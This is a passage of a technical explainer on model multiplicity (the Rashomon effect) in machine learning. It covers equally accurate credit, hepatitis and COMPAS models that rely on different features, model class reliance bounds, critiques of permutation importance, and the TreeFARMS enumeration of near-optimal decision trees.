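# Model multiplicity: why equally accurate models give different explanations, and what that means for science

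## How many models can fit the same data equally well

Model multiplicity, also called the Rashomon effect, occurs when several models predict about equally well on the same data but differ in some way that matters. They may depend on different features (input variables, such as a borrower's income) or give different predictions for the same person. People who only want good predictions on average can often ignore this, but it matters to anyone who fits a model to learn what drives an outcome, because the models may lead to different conclusions and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of them.

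FICO, a large American credit-scoring company, released a set of credit records in 2018 for a public competition on explaining models. Each record holds 23 features of a person's credit history, and the task is to predict whether that person will default on a loan. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fitted seven kinds of model to these records. Six of them classified between 72.0% and 73.8% of the test cases correctly. The seventh, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reached 69.7%. Each figure has a margin of roughly two percentage points either way, so the order of the top six could easily change on another sample.

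The group also measured how much four of the models depend on three of the features. To calculate this measure, called model reliance, they scrambled one feature at a time, giving each borrower another borrower's value, and divided the model's loss (a number for how badly it predicts) after scrambling by its loss before. A value of 1 means that the model does not depend on the feature, and a value of 1.18 means that scrambling the feature raises the loss by 18%.

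| Kind of model | Test accuracy | Reliance on external risk score | Reliance on credit inquiries in last six months | Reliance on share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

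Boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, depend most on the external risk score. So does the support vector machine, which draws a boundary between defaulters and the rest. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, depends most on revolving credit and barely uses the risk score. The additive risk model, which combines several small sub-scores, does not measurably depend on revolving credit. An analyst who fitted only one of the four would have a clear ranking of features to report and no sign that the other models' rankings differ.

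With three features and one way of fitting each kind of model, the comparison shows that rankings can reverse at similar accuracy. It doesn't measure the full range of reliance on a feature across all good models, which statisticians call model class reliance. Rudin and colleagues don't say why the rankings reverse, but features of credit history overlap a good deal, so a model that ignores one of them can probably recover much of its information from the others.

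### Breiman's argument

The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses to one incident report the same facts but give very different accounts of what happened (Breiman 2001, *Statistical Modeling*). In his example, an analyst has 30 features and wants the best linear regression that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five. The analyst usually keeps the set with the lowest error, but Breiman wrote that many others generally have an error within 1% of it.

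Breiman printed three equations to show what this could look like. One uses features 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, another 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the last 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only feature 8 occurs twice, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. He named no data set behind these equations, so they illustrate his argument but aren't evidence for it. His evidence came from his own experiments, each reported in a sentence or two. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, each time from new random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

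Breiman was criticizing his fellow statisticians, who would assume a form for the process that generated the data, fit it, check the fit, and then draw conclusions about nature from the coefficients. Two statisticians could do this with different models, pass the standard checks, and arrive at different mechanisms. With more than a few features, the usual tests of fit reject a model only when the misfit is extreme, so they would not distinguish between the two. Breiman proposed judging models by how well they predict new cases.

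Better prediction has not made the problem go away. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) argues that models have become less likely to resemble nature's workings as their predictions have improved, because the gains in image and language processing came from increasingly flexible models, which have more ways to predict well. D'Amour studies underspecification, in which models with equal test accuracy behave differently when conditions change.

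### The Rashomon set

An exact statement needs a few definitions. The loss of a model is a number that measures how badly it predicts, and lower is better; it may be the share of cases that the model gets wrong, or the average squared distance between prediction and truth. Held-out accuracy is accuracy on cases that the analyst kept aside and did not use for fitting. A model class is the set of models under consideration, for instance all decision trees of depth four or less. The tolerance, written ε, is how much worse than the best model another may be and still count as equally good. The Rashomon set then contains every model in the class whose loss lies within the tolerance of the best:

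R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

The set of models that fit the data about equally well contains every model f in F with L(f) ≤ L* + ε, where F is the model class, L(f) is the loss of f on the data, L* is the lowest loss that any model in F attains, and ε is the extra loss allowed. If the best model misclassifies 27% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that misclassifies at most 28%.

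For large model classes, nobody knows the best model, so *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) replaces L* with the test error of a satisfactory reference model. Researchers can list the complete set for some simple classes, such as small decision trees, but not for neural networks. The common substitute, as Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) describe in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, is to retrain from different random starting points and discard the models that miss the tolerance. This yields a sample of the set that leaves out models the training procedure never reaches.

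Researchers have to choose the tolerance ε, because the data do not determine it. Breiman's 1% was a fraction of the lowest error, while other authors use one percentage point of accuracy. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) sets ε at the point where the 95% confidence intervals of two models' error rates no longer overlap, so a larger data set gives a smaller tolerance. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) describes a similar method from forecasting, the Model Confidence Set, which keeps the models whose accuracies do not differ by a statistically significant amount. Statistical rules like these are easier to justify than a round number, but researchers still have to choose a confidence level. A claim that a problem has "many good models" therefore means little without the model class and ε.

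### Four ways in which good models differ

Feature importance measures how much a model, or the best possible prediction, depends on a feature across the whole data set. Model reliance is one version of it. An attribution scores each input feature's contribution to a single prediction. For example, revolving credit might have the highest importance across all borrowers, while a recent inquiry gets most of the weight in the attribution for one applicant.

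Equally good models can differ in their parameters, the numbers adjusted during fitting, but this is often harmless. Parikh notes in *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) that swapping neurons within a layer of a network, together with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of ten neurons can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways, all of which give identical predictions.

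They can also differ in the features they use, as the credit models do. Models that use different features can still make the same predictions. If one feature is an exact copy of another, one model can use the original and another the copy, and the two can agree on every case in the data.

Models with nearly equal accuracy can make different predictions for the same person, because accuracy is an average and the errors can fall on different people. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured this on the COMPAS data, which concern criminal defendants and reoffending. Switching from a baseline model to a competitor at most one percentage point less accurate could change the prediction for 17% of people. For example, a switch that corrects 8% of the predictions and spoils 9% changes 17% of them but lowers accuracy by only one point. Across all such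 competitors, 44% of people had a prediction that at least one would reverse. Even models with identical yes-or-no answers can assign different risks. Watson-Daniels and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, constructed an example in which two classifiers agree on every answer, but one gives a certain case a risk of 9.3% and the other gives it 40.0%.

Finally, models can make the same prediction for a case but have different explanations for it. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks and varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the data, or the random switching-off of neurons during training. They compared attributions between networks that had assigned a case to the same class. On tabular data, networks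 with different starting weights generally shared the fewest top-ranked features. Varying the starting weights also often produced a smaller Rashomon set but more disagreement in predictions than varying either of the other two sources. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much the choice among them matters. Two attribution methods often give different scores for the same model, so conflicting explanations are a sign of multiplicity only if the method stays fixed while the model changes.

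### Where the multiplicity comes from

Parikh groups the causes of model multiplicity into three types: statistical, structural and procedural. His manuscript is a synthesis with no new experiments, but the grouping is useful because each type calls for a different response.

Statistical multiplicity comes from finite and noisy data. With a handful of noisy measurements, a straight line, a parabola and a logarithmic curve may all fit about equally well, but with enough further measurements only one of them will. For classification, a standard bound on the gap between a model's loss on the sample and its loss in the population grows with √(d/n), where n is the number of cases and d measures the flexibility of the model class. Quadrupling the number of cases therefore halves the bound. Noise in the outcome counteracts the benefit of more data. Rudin and colleagues explain how noise leads to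 multiplicity. It makes the loss vary more from sample to sample, so flexible models do worse on new data than on old. The analyst responds by using a simpler model class, in which a larger fraction of the models comes close to the best.

Structural multiplicity remains no matter how much data of the same kind the analyst collects. Suppose X provides no further information about Z once Y is known. This pattern can come from a chain, in which X affects Y and Y affects Z, or from a fork, in which Y affects both X and Z. Changing X would change Z in the chain but not in the fork, which is the difference a scientist or policymaker would care about. Only an experiment, a new kind of measurement or an added assumption can distinguish the two. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for the general problem that evidence may fail to decide between rival theories.

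Procedural multiplicity comes from the analyst's choices and from the optimiser, the algorithm that searches for a low loss. The lasso, for example, is a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients and so sets many to zero. When features are strongly correlated, it tends to keep one and drop the rest, and which one it keeps can change with the sample or the strength of the penalty. The analyst may wrongly conclude that the dropped features are unrelated to the outcome.

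In practice, structural and procedural causes mix. Parikh counts the many low points in a neural network's loss as structural, but the low point a particular run reaches depends on its starting weights, which he counts as procedural. Rudin and colleagues cite MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as a case of large multiplicity, while Parikh cites it as a case of small multiplicity. Rudin and colleagues seem to be right by the definition of the Rashomon set, because almost any method does well on MNIST and so a great many models fall within the tolerance.

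Multiplicity also has a benefit. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that a large set of good models for noisy tabular data is likely to include simple ones, contrary to Breiman's belief that accurate models generally have to be complex. The credit data support her argument, since a decision tree with only seven leaves reaches about 72% accuracy on them. Such a small tree is easy to read and check, but it is still only one member of the Rashomon set, and other good models may use different features.

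### When important features become findings

A lender can pick any of the good credit models and lose little accuracy. In much research, however, the list of important features is itself the result, as when geneticists look for the genes that carry information about a trait. For such cases, Breiman suggested averaging over many good models, which tends to improve both stability and accuracy. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, reply that many different averages may also fit equally well, so researchers would still have to choose among them. D'Amour draws a comparison with causal inference, where averaging contradictory causal models that fit the same observations rarely gives the right answer.

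Breiman's paper reanalyzes data on 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died, with 19 features for each. A physician at Stanford had concluded that features 6, 12, 14 and 19 were the important ones. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron drew 500 samples from the same records and repeated a similar selection, and none of the four features was selected in more than 60% of the samples. Breiman identified features 7 and 11 as important using logistic regression, and 12 and 17 using a random forest. The random forest had an error of 12.3%, against 17.4% for the regression.

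Breiman concluded that the more accurate model gives the more reliable information. That is a reasonable basis for preferring the forest to the regression, but it does not distinguish between the two features that the forest picked out. A forest that used only feature 12 had an error of 14.3%, as did one that used only feature 17, and using both did no better. The two features are highly correlated, so either can replace the other, which also explains why neither appeared reliably in the redrawn samples. Predictive accuracy would have supported a paper that named feature 12 as the key to survival exactly as much as one that named feature 17, and neither model would have justified a doctor's decision to treat one rather than the other.

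## Proved limits on how much good models can rely on a feature

A forest that used only feature 12 of the hepatitis data predicted as well as one that used only feature 17, but Breiman knew this only because he had fitted both. To find out how far a conclusion depends on the choice of model, a researcher needs to know the least and the most that any good model can rely on a feature, including models nobody has fitted. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, showed how to calculate this range for some model classes and proved limits on how far a range calculated from a sample can be from the true one.

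### From one model to the whole Rashomon set

The calculation starts with model reliance, the measure behind the credit comparison. For a fitted model f, it is:

MR(f) = (loss of f after scrambling) / (loss of f before scrambling)

Scrambling a feature at random gives a slightly different answer each time. Fisher and colleagues avoid this by giving each case the feature value of every other case in turn and averaging the loss over all the pairs. Reliance can be below 1 when a model has the direction of a relationship wrong, because scrambling the feature then improves its predictions. In many such cases, another model in the class ignores the feature and predicts at least as well.

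Dropping a feature and fitting a new model shows whether the fitting procedure needs that feature. It doesn't measure how much any one model uses the feature, because the new model can recover much of the lost information from correlated features.

Model class reliance is the lowest and the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set:

MCR₋(ε) = min MR(f) and MCR₊(ε) = max MR(f), over all f in R(ε)

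Fisher and colleagues measure the tolerance from a reference model that the analyst fixes in advance. The reference could be a flowchart that an emergency room already uses, or a model fitted to separate data. If the reference belongs to the class, its loss cannot be lower than the best model's, so the resulting set contains every model within ε of the best and possibly others.

If the lower end of the interval is well above 1, every good model in the class depends on the feature, and an analyst who leaves it out will lose accuracy. If the upper end is close to 1, no good model depends on it much, and the analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. A wide interval that starts near 1 means that some good models ignore the feature while others depend on it heavily, so an analyst can't infer much about the other models from one fitted model's reliance. A narrow interval shows that a feature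 is robustly important only if the interval lies above 1. If it lies around 1, the feature is consistently unimportant, so Parikh's description of features with narrow intervals as robustly important doesn't always hold.

The interval applies to any model in the set, whichever algorithm produced it. But it gives only the two extremes, so a few unusual models could make it wide.

### Two features with almost the same information

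A small example shows how wide the interval can be. Suppose y = x1 + noise, where the noise has variance 1. The features x1 and x2 each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The model class contains all linear models, and the loss is the average squared error.

| Model | Loss | Loss after scrambling x1 | Reliance on x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| x2 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.0 |
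| 2·x1 − x2 | 1.02 | 8.98 | 8.8 |

The model that predicts y with x1 is wrong only by the noise, so its loss is 1. After x1 is scrambled, the model's error is the true x1 minus another observation's x1, plus the noise. These three terms are independent and each has variance 1, so the loss is 3.

The model that uses x2 has an additional error equal to the difference between x1 and x2. This difference has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02, so the model's loss is 1.02. Scrambling x1 doesn't change its loss, because the model doesn't use x1.

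The prediction 2·x1 − x2 equals x1 plus the same small difference, so its loss is also 1.02. After scrambling, the doubled x1 from another case contributes 4 to the loss, the sum of the case's own x1 and x2 contributes 3.98, and the noise contributes 1. The total is 8.98, about 8.8 times the original loss. The loss rises this much because the extra x1 and the −x2 nearly cancel only when x1 and x2 move together, and after scrambling they no longer do.

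With a tolerance of 2%, reliance on x1 therefore ranges from about 1 to 8.8. Reliance on x2 ranges from about 1 to 2.9, although x2 plays no part in producing y. These ranges are for the whole population, so more data would not narrow them at that tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5%, the range for x1 is about 1.5 to 5.5, and with no tolerance only the first model remains, with a reliance on x1 of 3. But an analyst with a few hundred cases would often fail to detect a 2% difference in loss between two of these models, so a 2% tolerance is not unreasonable.

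### What the bounds guarantee

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the interval from a sample. A model that looks good in the sample may predict poorly in the population, or the reverse, and the sample may also give a wrong value for its reliance. Fisher and colleagues proved an outer bound that allows for both errors, provided that the loss has a known ceiling. The analyst starts by enlarging the tolerance:

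ε_out = ε + 2B · √( ln(3/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of cases, B is the largest possible difference between a model's loss and the reference model's loss on a single case, and δ is the chance of error the analyst accepts. With this larger tolerance, the sample's Rashomon set very probably includes the population's most reliant good model. The analyst finds the highest reliance in the enlarged set and adds a margin for error in measuring reliance. The true upper end is no higher than this sum with probability at least 1 − δ. Subtracting the margin from the lowest reliance in the enlarged set gives a similar bound for the lower end.

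The outer bound can be much wider than the true interval, for example if the model in the sample that relies most on the feature got into the set by luck. Fisher and colleagues also proved an inner bound by reducing the tolerance so that, with high probability, only models that truly predict well remain. The proof requires that the model class not be too flexible. If the inner and outer bounds nearly coincide, the interval from the sample must be close to the true one.

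Both corrections slowly approach zero as the sample grows. For an analyst who counts misclassified cases, B is 1. With 10,000 cases and δ at 5%, the formula adds 2.9 percentage points to the tolerance, so a search meant to cover models within one point of the reference has to cover models within 3.9 points. Quadrupling the number of cases would only halve this addition. Fisher and colleagues call the resulting intervals "impractically large" and use the theorems only to justify the sample's interval as an estimate. They express the estimate's uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing cases and recalculates the interval for each.

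They tested this on simulated data with two features, trying to capture how much the best possible prediction relies on each one. They made the true relationship more and more curved but kept the model class linear. With moderate curvature, their intervals still contained the right value about as often as they should, while a standard bootstrap that refits one model each time had begun to fail. With stronger curvature both methods failed, and larger samples generally made the failures worse because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value. The failures arose mainly because the reliance the researchers wanted to capture was often outside the true limits for linear models. Their bootstrap intervals contained those limits at least 95.9% of the time in every scenario. These intervals were typically two to four times as wide as the standard ones.

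### How to calculate the interval

A model class such as all linear models has infinitely many members, so the analyst can't check each one. Fisher and colleagues instead treat each model as a point on a graph, with its loss on the horizontal axis and its loss after scrambling on the vertical axis. Reliance is the slope of the line from the origin to the point. The analyst chooses a weight and finds the model with the smallest weighted sum of the two losses. This gives a straight line that no model in the class can lie below. The tolerance limits how far to the right a good model can be, so together with the line it rules out all slopes below a certain value. A binary search over the weights then raises that value as far as possible.

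The upper end is harder to find, because the analyst has to look for models that do well on the real data and badly on the scrambled data. The function to be minimised is then usually no longer convex, or bowl-shaped, so an algorithm may stop at a low point that isn't the lowest.

Linear models with squared error avoid this difficulty. Both losses are quadratic functions of the coefficients, and so is any weighted sum of them. If the analyst also limits the size of the coefficients, minimizing that sum is a quadratic problem with one quadratic constraint, and known methods can find its true minimum even when it isn't convex. The same approach works for kernel models, which predict from a new case's similarity to a set of stored cases. These models can fit curves, but their loss is still quadratic in the weights on the stored cases.

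Neural networks have no such structure. Even finding the network with the lowest ordinary loss is an unsolved problem, so Fisher and colleagues left open how to compute model class reliance for neural networks. We can still use trained networks to find a minimum width for the interval. If one network in the Rashomon set has a reliance of 2, the upper end is at least 2, but another network in the set could have a reliance of 5.

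Researchers have since extended the work to more classes of model, including exact lists of good small decision trees. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists good risk scores, additive models and a kind of neural network that classifies by comparing parts of an input with learned prototypes. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) reports the lowest and highest reliance on a feature across 1,000 near-optimal logistic regressions, fitted to synthetic data with 1,000 features. It measures reliance by removing the feature's contribution to the prediction instead of scrambling the feature. The reported range does not limit how much models outside the saved 1,000 can rely on a feature.

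### What the COMPAS score depends on

Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe (now part of Equivant), keeps the model secret. COMPAS does not use race explicitly, but critics worry that it uses race indirectly, through related features.

The data came from public records in Broward County, Florida, and covered 3,373 defendants listed as African-American or Caucasian. The researchers predicted the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not reoffending itself, because they wanted to learn what the score depends on. They used 500 cases to choose a class of kernel models, fit a reference model and set the tolerance at 10% of the cross-validated loss. They then calculated the intervals on the other 2,873 cases.

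| Features scrambled together | Reliance of the reference model | Loss ratio after dropping the features and refitting | Range across good models | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior convictions and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.87 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

The range shows that a good model could depend on race and sex enough for its loss to rise by 56% after scrambling, even though the reference model hardly used them and dropping them slightly improved the predictions. An analyst with only those last two results might conclude that the score has nothing to do with either feature. In the sample, though, the highest reliance on race and sex is below the lowest reliance on the other three features. This ordering is less certain for the population, because the two bootstrap intervals overlap slightly.

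The intervals describe kernel models that imitate the COMPAS score. To apply them to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues assume that at least one good model in the class relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does, whether COMPAS uses those features or related ones missing from the data. This is weaker than assuming that COMPAS belongs to the class. But an outsider can't check it, and the failure of a similar assumption was the main reason the intervals were unreliable in the simulation with strong curvature.

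The study also sets no separate limit for race, because it scrambled race and sex together. Prior convictions can act as a proxy for race if the police arrest some groups more often for the same conduct, and the study counts reliance on convictions with age and felony charge, separately from race and sex. A low reliance on race and sex therefore doesn't show that the score treats racial groups alike. For age, convictions and felony charge, the upper end of 3.61 is also the highest value that any model in the class can reach, good or bad, because the researchers limited the size of the weights. COMPAS could depend on those features more than that.

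### Combinations that never occur

The main objection to model reliance is that scrambling a feature can create unrealistic cases. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Scrambling pregnancy creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's loss on them depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

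Hooker and Mentch tested the effect on simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 all had a coefficient of 1, and features 1 and 2 were correlated at 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked these two above features 3 to 5, and often above feature 9, whose coefficient was 1.2. Linear regression ranked the features correctly, because a linear model that fits well where there are data continues in the same straight line elsewhere. A random forest has to extrapolate to a new combination of features by averaging training cases that may be far from it. Neural networks gave more erratic predictions for such combinations, which also raised the loss.

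The choice of measure can matter with real data too. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high in importance when they scrambled its values and reused the fitted forest, but low when they scrambled its values and trained a new forest, which could use other features instead.

For model class reliance, the problem can be even greater. The upper end comes from the good model that does worst on the scrambled data, relative to its original loss. In a flexible class, many models make similar predictions where there are data and different ones elsewhere, so the maximum may come from a model that extrapolates especially badly. Unusual combinations of x1 and x2 also explain the reliance of 8.8 in the linear example, where the typical difference between the two is 0.14 in the data but 1.4 after scrambling.

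Fisher and colleagues recognised the problem and proposed a conditional version of reliance. It swaps a feature's values only between cases that match on all the other features, so every new combination could occur. For example, if wealth and age both predict promotion, swapping wealth only among people of the same age shows how much a model uses the information in wealth that age does not already provide. Exact matches are rare when there are many features or continuous ones, so the analyst can instead predict the feature from the others and swap only the residuals, the parts that this prediction misses. This works if the residuals are independent of the other features. Either way, the analyst needs more than the original model. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) make this point in the subtitle of *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*: variable importance "requires at least one more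 model".

In the linear example, conditional reliance on x1 is 1.04 for the model that uses x1 alone and 1.08 for 2·x1 − x2. The interval shrinks from about [1, 8.8] to about [1, 1.08]. These low values are correct for prediction, since x2 can replace x1 with almost no loss of accuracy. But x1 alone produces y, so a scientist who discarded x1 because of its low conditional reliance would discard the cause of y.

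The same thing happens in Hooker and Mentch's simulation. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, calculated each feature's true conditional importance. When the correlation between features 1 and 2 rises from 0 to 0.9, feature 1's importance falls from 0.167 to 0.033, below the 0.044 of feature 7, whose coefficient is half as large. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing correlated features in pairs and refitting, which can show that two features matter together even if neither is needed alone.

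Exchanging residuals can still produce impossible cases. For two features distributed evenly between 0 and 1, Borgonovo and colleagues found that some of the new cases fell outside this range. To fix this, they convert each feature to a normal distribution, exchange the residuals there and convert the result back. They proved that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features are jointly normal after the conversion, which means that a Gaussian copula describes their dependence.

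The correction made a large difference for data on 506 areas of Boston, used to predict house values. In a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features, ordinary scrambling of the share of land zoned for large lots increased the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values is only 84. With the correction, the increase was 0.72. Property tax and access to highways became the most important features in the regression, as they were for a neural network. A random forest, which the problem affected much less, depended most on the number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents. This suggests that better scrambling alone won't make models depend on the same features, although it isn't a clean case of multiplicity because the three models were not equally accurate.

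### Class, loss and tolerance

A proof about model class reliance applies only to the class, loss and tolerance the analyst chose. In the linear example, a scientist who knows that neither feature can lower y might allow only models without negative coefficients. This excludes 2·x1 − x2 and lowers the upper end of the interval for x1 from 8.8 to about 3.2. The narrower interval is only as reliable as the scientist's knowledge of the subject.

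Adding models to a class can widen or narrow the interval. If the reference model and tolerance stay the same, the interval cannot narrow. But if the analyst measures the tolerance from the best model and the larger class contains a better one, some of the old models may no longer count as good. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares good models from several classes with good decision trees alone. On one task, the importance values agreed across the models from several classes, but scrambling certain features reduced the loss for some of the trees. A neural network could solve this task perfectly, so few models that worked differently probably counted as good. A researcher who had looked only at trees would have wrongly attributed the disagreement to the data instead of the model class.

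The size of the interval also depends on the loss. If the features and noise in the linear example are normally distributed, switching from squared error to average absolute error changes a reliance of 8.8 to 3.0 and a reliance of 3 to 1.7, even though the models' predictions stay the same. An interval is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the loss, and intervals based on different losses are not comparable.

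Even if every good model relies heavily on a feature, changing that feature may not change the outcome. Fisher and colleagues proved a link between reliance and causal effects for a treatment that each patient either receives or doesn't, but only for the best possible prediction, not for every good model. The proof also requires that the data include everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and that every kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Under these conditions, reliance on the treatment increases with the size of its average effect and with how much that effect varies between patients. The best possible prediction could therefore rely heavily on a drug that helps half of the patients and harms the other half equally, even though the drug's average effect is zero.

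## Listing every near-optimal decision tree and additive model

Fisher and colleagues could find the lowest and highest reliance on a feature without examining every good model, but only for model classes whose loss has a convenient shape. The loss for decision trees doesn't, because changing a question near the top of a tree rearranges everything below it. However, if every feature has only two values and the trees have a maximum depth, there are finitely many trees. A program can then list every tree in the Rashomon set, and a researcher can find the range of reliance from the list.

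The obstacle is the number of trees. A tree is either a single leaf, which gives every case the same prediction, or a question about one of p features followed by two smaller trees. If no path asks the same question twice, the number of possible arrangements of depth d or less is:

N(d, p) = 1 + p · N(d − 1, p − 1)²

For 20 features and a depth of four, this gives about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) also cite this figure in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*. A computer that checked a billion trees per second would need more than 260 years to check them all.

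### Discarding trees before they are complete

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, found a way to skip nearly all of this work. Their algorithm, TreeFARMS, was the first to list the complete Rashomon set of small decision trees on real data. It scores each tree by an objective that combines error and size:

objective = share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

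The analyst chooses λ, the penalty that the objective adds for each leaf. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf raises the objective unless it corrects at least 1% of the cases. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose objective is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest one, so ε here is a fraction of the lowest objective.

Suppose the best tree has an objective of 0.30, for example from 26% errors and four leaves. A tolerance of 5% puts the threshold at 0.315. A tree with more than 31 leaves can't be in the set, even if it makes no errors.

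TreeFARMS builds trees from the top down. At each stage, some leaves of a partial tree are fixed and others can still be split. Further splits can't remove errors in the fixed leaves, and they can only increase the number of leaves. The error from the fixed leaves plus the penalty for the current number of leaves is therefore a lower bound on the objective of the partial tree and all its extensions. If the fixed leaves of a four-leaf tree misclassify 28% of all cases, the bound is 0.28 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.32. This exceeds 0.315, so TreeFARMS discards the tree and all its extensions, of which there may be billions.

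Xin and colleagues tighten the bound in two ways. First, they add the errors that no tree can avoid. When cases have identical features but different outcomes, every tree must misclassify at least as many of them as have the less common outcome. If these errors in the open leaves amount to 2% of the data, a partial tree's bound rises from 0.30 to 0.32, and the algorithm can discard the tree. Second, they account for the leaf that another split would add. A tree with a bound of 0.31 may belong in the set, but another split would raise the bound to 0.32, so the algorithm doesn't extend it.

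These rules never discard a good tree. An algorithm that looks for only the best tree can search less, because it can ignore anything worse than the best tree found so far. TreeFARMS adapts one such algorithm, GOSDT, but without two of its shortcuts, because they could remove trees only slightly worse than the best.

### Storing many trees in little space

A tree's errors and leaves are the totals from its two branches, so its objective is the sum of the branches' objectives. TreeFARMS can find the good subtrees for a group of cases once and reuse them wherever the same group appears. For example, young defendants with prior convictions form the same group whether a tree splits first on age or on convictions.

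Many subtrees also have exactly the same objective, because errors come in whole cases. TreeFARMS stores them together. Xin and colleagues illustrate this with ten cases, a threshold of 0.40 and a first question that sends five cases to each side. The left side has five possible subtrees and the right side three, which makes 15 combinations:

| Left branch | Right branch: one leaf, 0.20 (1 subtree) | Right branch: split, 0.10 (2 subtrees) |
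|---|---|---|
| One leaf, 0.30 (1 subtree) | 0.50, discarded | 0.40, 2 trees |
| Split, 0.20 (2 subtrees) | 0.40, 2 trees | 0.30, 4 trees |
| Split, 0.10 (2 subtrees) | 0.30, 2 trees | 0.20, 4 trees |

The algorithm keeps five pairs of references, which together represent 14 trees. In a deeper tree, each branch can represent thousands of subtrees, and the saving multiplies at every level.

The same storage makes it easy to sample trees fairly, because each entry records how many trees it represents. In the example, the program picks a random number from 1 to 14 and follows the counts down to the corresponding tree, so every tree is equally likely to be chosen. Sampling matters when the set is too large to list. For the COMPAS data, with λ at 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, the set contains about 10¹² trees.

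That number overstates how many different explanations there are. TreeFARMS leaves out splits whose two leaves give the same prediction, but it counts trees separately if they make the same splits in a different order. A tree that predicts reoffending only for young defendants with prior convictions can split on either feature first. Both versions have three leaves and make identical predictions, but TreeFARMS lists them separately.

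### How much of the set other methods find

With a complete list, researchers can check how well other methods sample the set. Xin and colleagues compared the list with trees from four common methods, using a tolerance of 10%. On Monk2, a small benchmark data set, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ trees in 46 seconds. A Bayesian method, which draws trees at random in proportion to how plausible the data make them, found 488 distinct trees in the same time. The other methods, including random forests and repeated fitting to subsets of the data, found around 20,000.

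Most of these trees weren't in the Rashomon set. In one comparison, only 196 of the 767 distinct trees from a random forest met the threshold. The methods also found the same trees repeatedly. A forest grows its trees greedily, choosing the split that looks best at each step, so it tends to miss trees whose first split is weaker but whose later splits make up for it. Random forests weren't designed to sample this set, so this isn't a criticism of their predictions. But it shows that an analyst who refits a model many times and always sees the same features may have seen only a tiny part of the good models.

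### Ranges of importance for trees

Xin and colleagues used this list, with a tolerance of 5%, to calculate how much every good tree relied on each feature. The lowest and highest values for each feature give the exact model class reliance. In a survey about coupons for bars, two features that record how often a person goes to bars had by far the highest minimum and maximum reliance. Every good tree relied on them, so this finding doesn't depend on which good tree is chosen.

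For COMPAS, several features based on the number of prior convictions had high upper ends, so some good trees depend on them heavily. Each feature is a yes-or-no question about that number, such as whether a defendant has more than three priors, and one question can often replace another. Even if every question had a low lower end, good trees might therefore still need information about prior convictions. To find out, a researcher would have to scramble all the questions about priors together.

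The values aren't directly comparable with those of Fisher and colleagues, because Xin and colleagues add the leaf penalty to the loss both before and after scrambling. If scrambling raises the error of a four-leaf tree from 26% to 39%, the ratio is 1.5 for the error alone but 1.43 with a penalty of λ = 0.01 per leaf.

The choice of loss can matter much more than this. On one data set where one outcome was far more common, the tree with the best objective had no questions and predicted the same outcome for everyone. When Xin and colleagues weighted the two outcomes equally, the best tree had six leaves. An analyst who reported the best tree's features would have named none in the first case and several in the second.

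The list also helps to explain why Breiman got a different tree after removing a few percent of his data. Xin and colleagues proved that the best tree for the reduced data is always in the Rashomon set for the full data if the tolerance is large enough:

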